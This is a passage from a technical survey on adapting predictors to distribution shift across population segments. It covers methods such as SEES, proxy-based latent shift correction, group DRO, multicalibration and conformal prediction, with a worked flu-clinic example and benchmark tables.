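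One test of the method used handwritten digits, coloured red or green, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the source, colour matched the label in 95% of pictures. The 21 targets ranged from a perfect match to a perfect mismatch. An ordinary predictor got steadily worse as the target moved away from the source. Predictors trained to ignore colour did equally well on every target. The adapted predictor matched them when colour and label were unrelated, and did better when the two were related in either direction, because colour was then a useful clue. It did better with 512 unlabelled pictures than with 64.

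The pattern was the same for chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the segment was the patient's sex. A simple model identified sex from the processed images more reliably than it identified fluid. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.97 for sex and 0.86 for fluid. Sun and colleagues accept that using sex in this way may be unwelcome or forbidden in some settings. Both tests also favour the method, because the researchers created the shifts by changing only how often each combination of label and segment occurred.

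They then tried four standard benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in the target and the share of cases in the largest composite group.

| Dataset | Label | Segment | Largest group, source to target | Ordinary training | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex | 44% to 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 73% to 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 49% to 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% |
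| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of a minority group | 55% to 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

In CelebA and MultiNLI the frequencies hardly changed, so there was little to correct. Adaptation helped on Waterbirds, where the largest group became much less common. On CivilComments the largest group became more common, and adaptation lowered performance by 3 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already fitted the predictor mainly to that group. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The adapted predictor was both trained differently and corrected, and none of the four tests included a version that used the true target frequencies, so we can't tell whether the loss came from the training or from a poor estimate of the frequencies.

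The method needs segment labels in the source data, but perhaps not for every case. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model on a small, fully labelled subset and used it to fill in the missing segment labels. They report good results on the benchmarks with up to 90% of the segment labels missing.

### A combination that never occurs in the source

The source may contain no cases with one of the composite labels, such as adults with flu. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can sometimes still recover the flu rate, provided the target records the segments.

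Their condition is that some feature values occur among adults without flu but never among adults with it. Suppose every adult with flu has a fever, and 54% of the second clinic's adults have no fever. None of that 54% has flu. The source data show that 90% of adults without flu have no fever, so adults without flu make up 54/90 = 60% of the clinic's adults, and the other 40% have flu. An adult there with a fever therefore has a 40/46 ≈ 87% chance of having flu.

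We can't check this condition in the source, because the source contains no adults with flu. If only 60% of adults with flu had a fever, as in the original flu table, the estimate would be 22% when the true flu rate was 40%.

Ying and colleagues removed all the pictures of waterbirds on water from the source and kept them in the target. In most settings their method did better than using the source predictor unchanged or assuming pooled label shift. The method could do worse than both when another combination of bird and background also became very rare.

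### Segments defined by an unknown feature

The sparse joint shift of Chen and colleagues is within-segment label shift with segments defined by some small set I of the recorded features, which the analyst has to find. If x_I stands for those features, it requires

Q(other features | x_I, y) = P(other features | x_I, y)

If the label's relation to everything else also stays fixed given x_I, only the mix of segments has changed. Chen and colleagues call this special case sparse covariate shift.

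The importance weights show why two analysts who choose different segments can be forced to agree, as in the earlier example of age and sex. Suppose one uses the features in I, with weights w, the other uses those in J, with weights w′, and both reproduce the target's feature distribution exactly. Subtracting one reproduction from the other gives

Σ [w(x_I, y) − w′(x_J, y)] P(x, y) = 0

where the sum runs over the labels. The bracket depends only on y and on the features in I and J. If we hold those features fixed and vary the rest, the bracket stays the same while P(x, y) changes. When the distributions of the remaining features are linearly independent across the labels, every bracket must be zero, so the two analysts agree. Chen and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for a unique answer, and that without it some shifts have more than one.

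The flu clinic shows how the search can fail. Suppose it records only age and fever, half its patients are children in both populations, and the flu rate rises from 20% to 50% among children but stays at 20% among adults. Segmenting by age reproduces the target's features exactly and gives the correct overall flu rate, 35%. Segmenting by fever also reproduces them exactly, but it implies that no feverish patient has flu and that 44% of the others do, for an overall rate of 26%. This second answer is medically implausible, but the target's ages and fevers can't rule it out. Allowing even half of the features to define the segments is too many here, because the two candidate sets together leave no other feature to compare.

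A third feature would settle the matter. Suppose 70% of patients with flu and 20% of patients without it have a cough, regardless of age or temperature. If no feverish patient had flu, 20% of feverish patients would have a cough, whereas the true figure would be 56%.

Chen and colleagues give two versions of their search algorithm, SEES, which allows at most m features to define the segments:

- **For discrete features**, SEES tries every set of m features. For each set, it fits the weights by linear regression, so that the weighted source matches the target in a collection of frequency tables. Each table covers the predicted label and 2m features, including the candidate set. SEES keeps the set with the smallest total mismatch.
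- **For continuous features**, it builds the weight from simple functions chosen in advance and maximises the likelihood of the target features, with a penalty for using many features. (The published formula adds the penalty to the quantity being maximised, which must be a slip, since a penalty has to be subtracted.)

They proved that, with enough data, the discrete version of SEES finds the right set with high probability, and that the error in the weights then shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the sample size.

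One test of SEES used Covid-19 records arranged so that 40% of both younger and older people tested positive in the source, while 50% of younger people and 80% of older people tested positive in the target. The age distribution hardly changed, so comparing the features one at a time would not have pointed to age. SEES correctly identified age and estimated that the predictor's accuracy had changed by 16.7 points, when the true change was 15.5. Black box shift estimation, which assumes pooled label shift, gave 26.3 points, and a covariate-shift method gave 1.6.

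That shift satisfied the assumption by design. The next table shows the methods' typical error, in percentage points, in estimating the change in accuracy under natural shifts. The shift was between US states in the first two tasks and between years in the third.

| Task | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
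| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues report reducing the error by up to 66%, from 5.0 to 1.7. Compared with the better of the two standard methods, the continuous version reduced the error by 44%, 37% and 19%, and for health insurance the discrete version did slightly worse than the label-shift method. These gains on natural shifts are still useful, but they don't show that SEES found the right segments, because a wrong set of features can also give a good estimate of accuracy. When pure label shift held, both versions did slightly worse than the method designed for it.

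Tasche found inconsistencies in how SEES chooses between sets of features. The discrete version evaluates each feature, such as age or sex, using tables that include that feature. If the real shift doesn't exactly fit the pattern for either age or sex, SEES may choose one only because its tables were easier to match. A close match is weak evidence in any case, since covariate shift can match any target features exactly.

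Tasche also suggests searching only the sets of features that leave out just one feature. This would be enough because label shift within segments still holds after we split them by more of the recorded features. This search is much faster, but any two such sets together contain every feature, so the uniqueness result no longer applies. With only age and fever, it produces exactly the two candidates that we could not tell apart.

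### Segments recorded in neither population

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) assumes segment-mix shift and studies the case where the segments are not recorded in either population.

Their correction starts by averaging over the segments:

Q(y|x) = Σ Q(y|x, s) Q(s|x)

Nothing changes inside a segment, so we can replace Q(y|x, s) with P(y|x, s). By Bayes' rule, Q(s|x) = P(x|s) Q(s) / Q(x), and P(x|s) = P(s|x) P(x) / P(s). Dropping the factor P(x) / Q(x), which is the same for every label, gives

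Q(y|x) ∝ Σ P(y|x, s) P(s|x) × Q(s) / P(s)

where both sums run over the segments. If the first clinic recorded age, it would know everything here except Q(s), which it could estimate as in label shift, with the segment in place of the label. The fever rate is 42% among children and 20% among adults, so an overall rate of 37.6% means that 80% of the second clinic's patients are children. One fever rate is enough because there is only one unknown. The share of children among feverish patients then rises from 67.7% to 89.4%, and the chance of flu given fever falls from 48.4% to 44.7%.

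If neither clinic recorded age, we don't even know what the segments are. The same records then allow several answers:

| Hidden segments | Equivalent assumption | Flu rate at the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | Only the age mix changes | 20.0% |
| Patients with and without a fever | Covariate shift | 22.7% |
| Patients with and without flu | Label shift | 32.0% |

In each row, only the mix of the hidden segments changes. All three rows fit both the first clinic's complete records of fever and flu and the second clinic's fever rate. Assuming that some hidden mix has changed is therefore not enough to identify the second clinic's flu rate.

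### Concepts and proxies

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues get the extra information from two more variables, which need to be recorded only in the source data. The first is a proxy, w, which is a noisy indicator of the segment. Within a segment, it must be unrelated to all the other variables. The second is a concept, c, which summarises the information in the features about the label. Among examples with the same concept and segment, the features must be unrelated to the label.

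For the flu clinic, the proxy could be whether a patient came with a parent, and the concept could be the doctor's overall impression before the flu test. Take 1,000 source patients who gave the doctor the same impression. Unknown to the analyst, half are children, of whom 50% have flu, 80% have a fever and 90% came with a parent. The other half are adults, and their figures are 80%, 60% and 10%. The analyst sees only the first two columns of numbers:

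| Patients | All | With flu | With flu, minus half of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, with a parent | 390 | 204 | 9 |
| Fever, without a parent | 310 | 236 | 81 |
| No fever, with a parent | 110 | 61 | 6 |
| No fever, without a parent | 190 | 149 | 54 |

Half of these children have flu, so subtracting half of each total removes the children from the last column and leaves only the adults' contribution. Within one segment, coming with a parent is unrelated to fever, so the ratio of those who came with a parent to those who didn't must be the same with and without a fever. Here the ratios are 9 to 81 and 6 to 54, which both equal 1 to 9, so 10% of adults came with a parent. Subtracting 80% of each total removes the adults instead and shows that 90% of children came with a parent. No other percentage makes the two ratios equal, so the analyst can find both the 50% and the 80% without knowing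 anyone's age.

In general, let A be the matrix of P(x, w|c) and B the matrix of P(y, x, w|c) for one label y and one concept c. The percentages are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B, and its eigenvectors give P(w|s). From these we can work out P(s|x) and P(y|x, s), then use the target's features to estimate Q(s) / P(s). The calculation doesn't identify which segment is the children, but this doesn't matter because the correction sums over all the segments.

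This requires every segment in the target to occur in the source. The features and the proxy must each take at least as many values as there are segments, and their distributions must differ enough between segments for the matrices to have full rank. Given the concept, the chance of the label must also differ between any two segments. For example, if 50% of the adults in the table also had flu, subtracting half of each total would remove everyone.

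The conditions on the proxy and concept are hard to satisfy and, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge, typically impossible to test. The proxy violates its condition if sicker children are more likely to come with a parent, and the concept violates its condition if fever is a sign of flu beyond what the doctor's impression captures.

The experiments simulated two segments and were designed so that an uncorrected predictor would do badly. The first segment made up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. For continuous features, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data into a hidden category and then reconstructs the data from it. In the structured version, the network could reconstruct each variable only from the variables the assumptions allow.

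| Method | AUC in the target |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weighting with the true weights | 0.685 |
| Black box shift estimation | 0.679 |
| Autoencoder without the structure | 0.673 |
| Structured autoencoder | 0.813 |
| Correction with segments known in the source | 0.917 |
| Training on target labels | 0.919 |

The structured autoencoder recovers about half of the lost performance, and the result without the structure suggests that the gain comes from the assumptions. The comparison with label shift is uninformative because, with two labels, a label-shift correction raises or lowers every prediction without changing their order, and AUC depends only on the order. Even a perfect correction would have left the AUC at 0.686. The covariate-shift result is also misleading, because the uncorrected predictor is already the right one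 under covariate shift and the extra loss comes from the weighting.

Direct calculation with the eigenvalues reduced the typical error in the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056 in a simpler simulation with discrete features. With continuous features and a very noisy proxy, it did worse than no correction.

### Must the standard corrections fail?

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that when a latent mix changes, assuming covariate shift or label shift must produce an error. For covariate shift, the error is

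P(y|x) − Q(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, s) [P(s|x) − Q(s|x)]

They point out that the individual terms are not zero, but they can still add up to zero. The differences in brackets always add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. So if P(y|x, s) is the same in every segment, the whole error is zero. Suppose 50% of feverish patients and 5% of the others have flu at any age, and fever is more common among children. A clinic with more children will have more fever and more flu, but covariate shift will hold exactly. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that P(y|x) also doesn't change if x reveals the segment perfectly.

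The errors can also cancel when the segments differ. Suppose the chance of flu given fever is 40% for children, 50% for adults and 60% for elderly people. If each population has as many feverish children as feverish elderly people, the overall chance of flu given fever is 50% in both, however many adults there are.

With only two segments, the error is the difference between their chances of flu multiplied by the change in their shares. For feverish patients at the flu clinic, this is 17.1 points times 21.7%, or 3.7 points. Covariate shift therefore holds more closely when x predicts the segment better, because the segment's share at each x then hardly changes.

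The argument about label shift has the same flaw. The error is proportional to

Σ P(y|x, s) P(s|x) × [Q(y) / P(y) − Q(s) / P(s)]

and again the terms can have opposite signs. Suppose 10% of children and 30% of adults have flu, but flu causes a fever equally often in both groups, and so do other illnesses. When the share of children rises from 50% to 80%, the flu rate falls from 20% to 14%. The bracket for flu is 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.9 for children and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for adults. Three times as many of the source's flu patients are adults, so the terms cancel and the label-shift correction is exactly right.

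Latent segments therefore make a standard correction fail only if they differ in the conditional distribution that the correction holds fixed and those differences don't cancel.

### Several source populations

Identifying hidden segments is more than a predictor needs. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid this step with a bridge function, h(w, x), which links the proxy directly to the label. With several source populations, they look for a function that satisfies

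E_r[y|x] = Σ h(w, x) P_r(w|x)

in every source population r, where the sum runs over the values of the proxy. They then apply the same function to the target's proxy distribution, Q(w|x). This version doesn't need a concept, but the target has to record the proxy.

Suppose two flu clinics provide labelled data, and neither records age. Half of the first clinic's patients are children, compared with 20% of the second's. As before, 90% of children and 10% of adults come with a parent.

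| Feverish patients | Came with a parent | Have flu |
|---|---|---|
| First source clinic | 64.2% | 48.4% |
| Second source clinic | 37.5% | 54.1% |
| Target clinic | 81.5% | 44.7% |

The bridge function is the straight line through the points for the two source clinics. Extending it to 81.5% gives 44.7%, which is the correct chance of flu for a feverish patient at a clinic with 80% children. The line works because both columns are averages over the same hidden mix of children and adults.

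With more segments, we need more clinics. Tsai and colleagues proved that, under suitable rank conditions, it is enough for the number of source populations and the number of proxy values to each be at least the number of segments. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of source populations is enough in general, but if the relationships are smooth, the error should shrink as the number of populations grows.

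There is also a version for a single source population. It uses a concept as well as a proxy, and both must be recorded in the target data. The earlier method needs neither in the target data, but it has to recover the hidden segments and assumes there are finitely many.

In three simulated tasks with three source populations each, the bridge method had a higher AUC than the best alternative, by a large margin in the first task and a small one in the others. Its AUC was 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857, compared with 0.806, 0.916 and 0.848 for the best alternatives and 0.943, 0.943 and 0.888 for training on target labels.

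The results on real chest X-rays were mixed. The task was to predict whether a radiologist had found nothing abnormal, and the researchers resampled the data to change how this label related to the patient's sex. They used the patient's age as the proxy and the text of the radiology report as the concept. The single-source version recovered much of the performance lost to the shift, but the version with two source populations did no better than similar predictors trained only on source data.

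Tsai and colleagues suggest that they had too few source populations, or that the populations were too similar given the amount of noise. The hidden segment made up 10% of one source population and 20% of the other. In the flu example, this would be like extending a line far beyond the two nearby points that define it, so a small error in either point becomes a large error in the target. The proxy may also be a problem. They chose age because they expected it to be related to abnormal findings, but a valid proxy must be unrelated to the label within each segment.

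A proxy may also fail to distinguish some segments. For example, knowing whether a patient came with a parent doesn't help tell a 30-year-old from an 80-year-old. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) groups together all the segments that produce the same proxy distribution. It requires the source populations to mix these groups in sufficiently different ways, which is less demanding than distinguishing every segment. Its method chooses which populations to collect proxies from, and had lower errors than earlier methods on simulated and partly simulated data.

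This works only if the proxy reflects the differences that matter for the label. Suppose younger and older adults have fevers equally often, but a feverish older adult is less likely to have flu. If older adults replace younger ones at the target clinic, the flu rate falls while the fever and parent records stay the same. No method could detect the change from those records. Rahiminasab and colleagues assume that such differences show up between their groups, and acknowledge that they can't test this directly. As an indirect check, they suggest trying better proxies or more varied source populations. If these reveal more about the hidden mix but don't improve predictions in the target, the proxy is probably missing the change that matters. Checking whether predictions improve requires at least a few labels from the target.

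## Will the predictor transfer to a population with a different make-up?

A clinic that takes over a flu predictor may not have the data to correct it, so it needs to know whether the predictor will work unchanged. Under within-segment covariate shift, a correct segment-aware predictor will work unchanged wherever the old and new populations overlap.

A segment-blind predictor generally won't transfer, because the chance of flu given fever is an average over the age groups. As we saw, it falls from 48.4% to 44.7% when the share of children rises from 50% to 80%. It can also change even if the age mix stays the same. If half the patients are still children, but 60% of the children have a fever instead of 42%, children make up 75% of feverish patients instead of 68%, and the chance of flu given fever is 47.1% instead of 48.4%.

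| What changes | Segment-aware predictor needs | Segment-blind predictor generally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of segments | Nothing | The new mix |
| Features within segments (covariate shift) | Nothing | The new share of each segment at each x |
| Label frequencies within segments (label shift) | New label frequencies in each segment | New label frequencies in each segment, and the new mix |

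None of this helps with a segment that is missing from the source. If the second clinic treats infants and the first never did, we can't use the source data to estimate how likely a feverish infant is to have flu, unless we assume that infants resemble some other group.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, make an assumption of this kind for images. The source might contain photographs of poodles eating dog food, and the target photographs of Labradors eating meat. They assume that each target subpopulation has a counterpart of the same class in the source, and that a chain of slightly altered pictures connects the two. A classifier whose answers rarely change under slight alterations then carries the label "dog" from the poodles to the Labradors. They proved that its target error is at most

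max[(c + 1) / (c − 1), 3] × 8rμ / γ

μ is an upper bound on how often a slight alteration changes the correct label, and c measures how much a set of pictures grows when we add its neighbours. The original source classifier favours the right class by a margin of at least γ in every subpopulation, and r is the largest ratio of a subpopulation's target share to its source share. With c = 1.5, r = 2, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1%, the limit is 16%. The theorem requires the features to determine the label, and fever doesn't. We also can't confirm from unlabelled pictures that the counterparts belong to the same class.

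### What the worst group guarantees

Under within-segment label shift, a predictor's miss rate and false alarm rate in each segment stay the same, although its probabilities go out of date. The target error is a weighted average of these rates, as in Asiaee and Aryan's formula, so it can't exceed the largest of them. That is the error in the worst group, where each group combines a label with a segment. This limit holds whether or not the predictor uses the segment, and the clinic can calculate it without any target data.

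The rule "fever means flu" is wrong for 10% of children with flu, 30% of children without it, 40% of adults with flu and 10% of adults without it. Its target error is therefore at most 40%, whatever the mix of these four groups. If only the age mix changes, the error can't exceed 26%, because the rule's error rate is 26% for children and 16% for adults. The 26% limit can fail if the flu rate within an age group also changes. For example, if 80% of target patients are adults, and 60% of the adults and 20% of the children have flu, the error is 27.6%.

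Neither limit holds under within-segment covariate shift, which keeps the error rate the same only within each combination of feature and segment. The overall error rate therefore can't exceed that of the worst combination, which here is feverish children, for whom the rule is wrong 57.1% of the time. Such a limit is seldom useful, because with many features the predictor will usually do no better than a coin toss on some rare combination.

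### Training for the worst group

If the worst group limits the target error, we can train a predictor to make that group's error as small as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It chooses the predictor f that solves

min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g]

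where ℓ is the loss and g is the group. Their groups combine a label with an attribute such as a photograph's background, so the method prepares for every target that within-segment label shift allows. It needs to know the group of each training case, but the finished predictor doesn't use the group.

Three segment-blind rules for the flu clinic show what this costs:

| Rule | Average error in the source | Error in the worst group |
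|---|---|---|
| Never diagnose flu | 20% | 100% |
| Diagnose flu in every patient with a fever | 21% | 40% |
| The same, plus a random 1 in 11 of the other patients | 26.4% | 36.4% |

Never diagnosing flu has the lowest average error of any rule based on fever alone, but it misses everyone who has flu. The last rule has the lowest possible worst-group error. It makes fewer mistakes at a clinic where every patient is an adult with flu, but more at an ordinary clinic. If a clinic can estimate its own group frequencies, adapting to them may be better than minimising the worst-group error, as it was in Sun and colleagues' tests on coloured digits.

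Neural networks can fit every training case perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large weights. The table compares ordinary networks trained to the end with group DRO networks stopped early.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO |
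|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but they compared it with ordinary networks that they had also stopped early. Compared with the fully trained ordinary network, early-stopped group DRO has 4.1 points lower average accuracy on Waterbirds. With the strong penalty instead of early stopping, the drop is 0.7 points, and worst-group accuracy is 84.6%. These averages are for test data with the same mix of groups as the source. In a target where the rare groups are common, group DRO could have the higher average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that group DRO reaches 91.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds.

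The guarantee depends on the true error in each group, which can be much higher than the training error when the group is small. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land. One network trained with group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on test pictures than on training pictures in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the analyst tunes, so that training concentrates more on small groups.

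### Inferring the groups

Recording the group of every training case is expensive, so several methods estimate the groups instead. *ProME* first trains a network briefly, then measures how much closer each picture is to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class, and splits the pictures at the median. On Waterbirds, 68% of the pictures in the lower half showed a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, compared with 1% in the upper half. ProME then trains the network to do about equally well on both halves.

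Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 83.4% for group DRO and 59.1% for ordinary training. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers with different procedures, so the comparison is approximate.

ProME also uses group labels in a separate validation set to refit the network's last layer and choose between versions of the network. This step seems to matter most. In a controlled test on Waterbirds, four variants had worst-group accuracies between 69% and 81% before the refitting and between 90% and 92% after it. One variant, which had no penalty for unequal performance on the two halves, finished at 90.7%. Refitting the last layer on training pictures, which the network had already seen, gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 92.5% using the validation pictures.

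The paper also gives an upper limit on the error in the worst true group:

average error + √[(K − 1)V] + ρ

where K is the number of inferred groups and V is the variance of their error rates. Each true group must be within a distance ρ of some inferred group, where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any event. The paper doesn't estimate ρ, but we can show that it is large for Waterbirds. There are four true groups, which don't overlap, and only two inferred ones. The shares of the true groups add up to 100% in each inferred group, so at least one true group makes up no more than half of either. That puts ρ at 0.5 or more, and the formula can't guarantee better than 50% accuracy in the worst group. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results, which rely on some group labels.

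### Multicalibration

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, describe a way to prepare one predictor for many targets under covariate shift. If age is one of the features, this is within-segment covariate shift. The predictor p(x) must satisfy

|E_P[c(x) (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen collection. If c is 1 for children and 0 for adults, for example, the condition limits the average error of the predictions for children. Kim and colleagues call this multicalibration, and note that it is the weaker of two conditions with that name.

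To see why this helps with transfer, let c be the importance weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x). Weighting turns source averages into target averages, so under covariate shift

E_P[w(x) (y − p(x))] = E_Q[y] − E_Q[p(x)]

The left side is between −α and α, so the average prediction in the target is within α of the true flu rate. If the collection contains only an approximation to w, the error can grow by at most the average difference between w and the approximation in the source. For any target, the estimate is therefore nearly as good as one from importance weights fitted to that target. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability.

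The segment-blind fever predictor is calibrated in the source but fails this condition. Its average prediction is 24.5% for children and 15.5% for adults, although 20% of each group have flu. At the clinic with 80% children, its average prediction is therefore 22.7%, while the true rate is still 20%. If we subtract 4.5 points from every child's prediction and add 4.5 points to every adult's, the average is right in both age groups, and so in any mix of the two.

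However, a feverish adult now gets a 52.9% chance of flu instead of the correct 60%. If the share of adults with a fever rose from 20% to 60%, the average prediction for adults would be 36.5%, but 40% of them would have flu. To prepare the predictor for that change, we must include functions in the collection that depend on both age and fever. The MCBoost algorithm makes such corrections automatically. It fits a regression to the predictor's errors, adjusts the predictions accordingly, and repeats until the regression finds no pattern in the remaining errors.

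Kim and colleagues tested the approach on two US health surveys linked to death records, with 20,050 adults in the source and 19,738 in the target. The task was to estimate the share who died within 15 years, which was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. The last column below averages the absolute errors they report for 12 groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity.

| Method | Fitted to target features? | Error for everyone (points) | Average error in 12 groups (points) |
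|---|---|---|---|
| Source death rate | No | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Importance weights | Yes | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Separate importance weights for each group | Yes | – | 1.7 |
| Random forest | No | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Random forest with MCBoost | No | 0.5 | 1.1 |

MCBoost reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points among people aged 75 and over. It beat the separate weights in only 7 groups, but those weights need new target data and a new model for each population. Some errors are also large relative to the true rate, such as the 1.8-point error for people aged 18 to 24, of whom only 2.2% had died.

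A second experiment showed that the choice of collection matters. Kim and colleagues estimated voting rates from online interviews and exaggerated the differences between the source and the target. Corrections based on a linear regression worked well. Corrections based on decision trees worked when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but left considerable errors when a logistic formula had generated it.

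The condition so far concerns averages, but a clinic also wants the right chance of flu for each patient. A stronger version requires the condition to hold separately at each value of the prediction. A predictor that meets it stays calibrated in every target whose importance weight is in the collection. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to making predictions and measuring their uncertainty in unseen targets. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to the target.

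In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) allow the functions in the collection to depend on the label as well as the features. If the collection includes the full importance weight Q(x, y) / P(x, y), the predictor stays calibrated in the target population Q even when P(y|x) changes. But a useful predictor of this kind may not exist.

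Suppose label shift holds and the flu rate may be either 20% or 50%. Consider the patients to whom a predictor gives a chance v of having flu. When the rate rises from 20% to 50%, their odds of flu quadruple, so the same v can be right at both rates only if it is 0 or 1. A predictor that stays calibrated at both rates must therefore be certain and correct about every patient. Fever can't provide that certainty, so the clinic has to estimate the new flu rate and correct the predictions.

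Under other shifts, a predictor can be calibrated in several populations, but it may have to ignore useful features to achieve this. Wu and colleagues proved that relabelling such a predictor's outputs can't reduce its squared error in any target population their result covers. A predictor that uses the features differently might still have lower error.

In a test on census incomes, with occupations as the segments, the method reduced the typical error from 0.487 to 0.428. Training on target labels gave an error of 0.332, so the method closed 38% of the gap. In a test on estimating poverty from satellite images, the correlation between prediction and truth in the worse of urban and rural areas rose from 0.48 to 0.50. The standard error was 0.07, so the rise could be due to chance.

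### Prediction sets

A clinic may prefer a prediction set to a single probability. To include the right diagnosis 90% of the time, conformal prediction scores each labelled source case by how poorly its true label fits the predictor's output, then finds the threshold that 90% of the scores fall below. A new patient's set contains every label that scores below the threshold.

The 90% is an average over the source population. Suppose the sets include the right diagnosis for 98% of children and 82% of adults. At a clinic where 80% of patients are adults, they include it only 85.2% of the time. According to *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a predictor can even reach 90% by succeeding on familiar kinds of cases while failing on unfamiliar ones. A practical compromise is to require 90% in each group.

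If the clinic chooses a separate threshold for each age group so that both reach 90%, every mix of children and adults will also reach 90%. By the same worst-group argument, to handle label shift within age groups, the clinic needs a threshold for each combination of label and age group. Small groups make these thresholds less precise.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers segment-mix shift when the target doesn't record the segments. They train a classifier to predict the segment from the features and use its output to weight the source scores. One version chooses a threshold for each new case, and another averages the classifier's output over the whole target. They prove that both reach the intended coverage if the classifier's probabilities are right, in a suitable average sense, in every possible target.

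The averaged version's condition fails for the flu clinic, although Wang and colleagues consider it easy to satisfy. In the source, 67.7% of patients with a fever and 42.0% of those without one are children. Averaging these probabilities over the second clinic's patients, 37.6% of whom have a fever, gives 51.7% children instead of the true 80%. The chance that a feverish patient is a child depends on the age mix, so a classifier trained on one mix is wrong for another. As before, the clinic could instead estimate the age mix by treating age as the label. The problem is much smaller for pictures that clearly reveal their segment.

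*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) builds prediction intervals for continuous outcomes under within-segment label shift. In the main example, cheap sensors help predict the pollution level that an accurate instrument would record, and the weather defines the segments. Pollution and weather may both change, but the sensors must respond the same way to a given pollution level in given weather. The method then weights the source scores by Q(y, s) / P(y, s), the usual weight for within-segment label shift.

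To estimate Q(y|s), Choi looks for the distribution of pollution levels that best explains the sensor readings in the target. For example, if a reading is twice the pollution level plus noise that averages zero, an average reading of 2 means an average level of 1.

The spread of pollution levels is harder to estimate than the average when the sensors are noisy. Suppose pollution has a variance of 1 and the sensor adds noise with a variance of 9, so the readings have a variance of 10. If we overestimate that total by 5%, we get 10.5, and subtracting the noise variance leaves 1.5 for pollution, which is 50% too high. Prediction intervals based on this estimate will have the wrong width.

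In simulations, Choi's intervals were about 8% shorter than those based on pooled label shift, with similar coverage. On real air-quality data, Choi's intervals improved coverage when Choi constructed the shift to satisfy the assumption. But for natural shifts, from spring to autumn and from one year to the next, they contained the true value much less often than intended. Sensors can age, which would break the assumption.

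### Unequal performance between segments

A clinic will usually find that its predictor has different error rates for children and adults. Even the best possible predictor can have such a difference, so it isn't necessarily a fault. In the flu example, the segment-aware rule with the fewest errors diagnoses flu in feverish adults but never in children, because most feverish children don't have flu. It is wrong for 20% of children and 16% of adults, and it finds 60% of the adults with flu but none of the children with flu. No other rule based on fever and age makes fewer errors in either group. The clinic may still reject this rule if missing a case of flu is worse than a false alarm.

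Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, compare ways in which subpopulations can differ. Even the best predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well across subpopulations in any of these cases. Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking whether a difference in performance remains after making the subpopulations comparable in some other respect.

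Suppose again that, at any age, 50% of patients with a fever and 5% of those without one have flu, and that 60% of children and 20% of adults have a fever. The rule "fever means flu" is wrong for 32% of children and 14% of adults. If we reweight the adults so that 60% of them have a fever, their error rate is also 32%. The difference is entirely due to how common fever is, and giving the predictor each patient's age would not help.

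What we need to match depends on how the segments differ:

- **Only P(x) differs:** matching the features removes the difference in performance, for any segment-blind predictor and for a correct segment-aware one.
- **Only P(y) differs, with P(x|y) the same:** matching the labels removes it, but in general only for segment-blind predictors.
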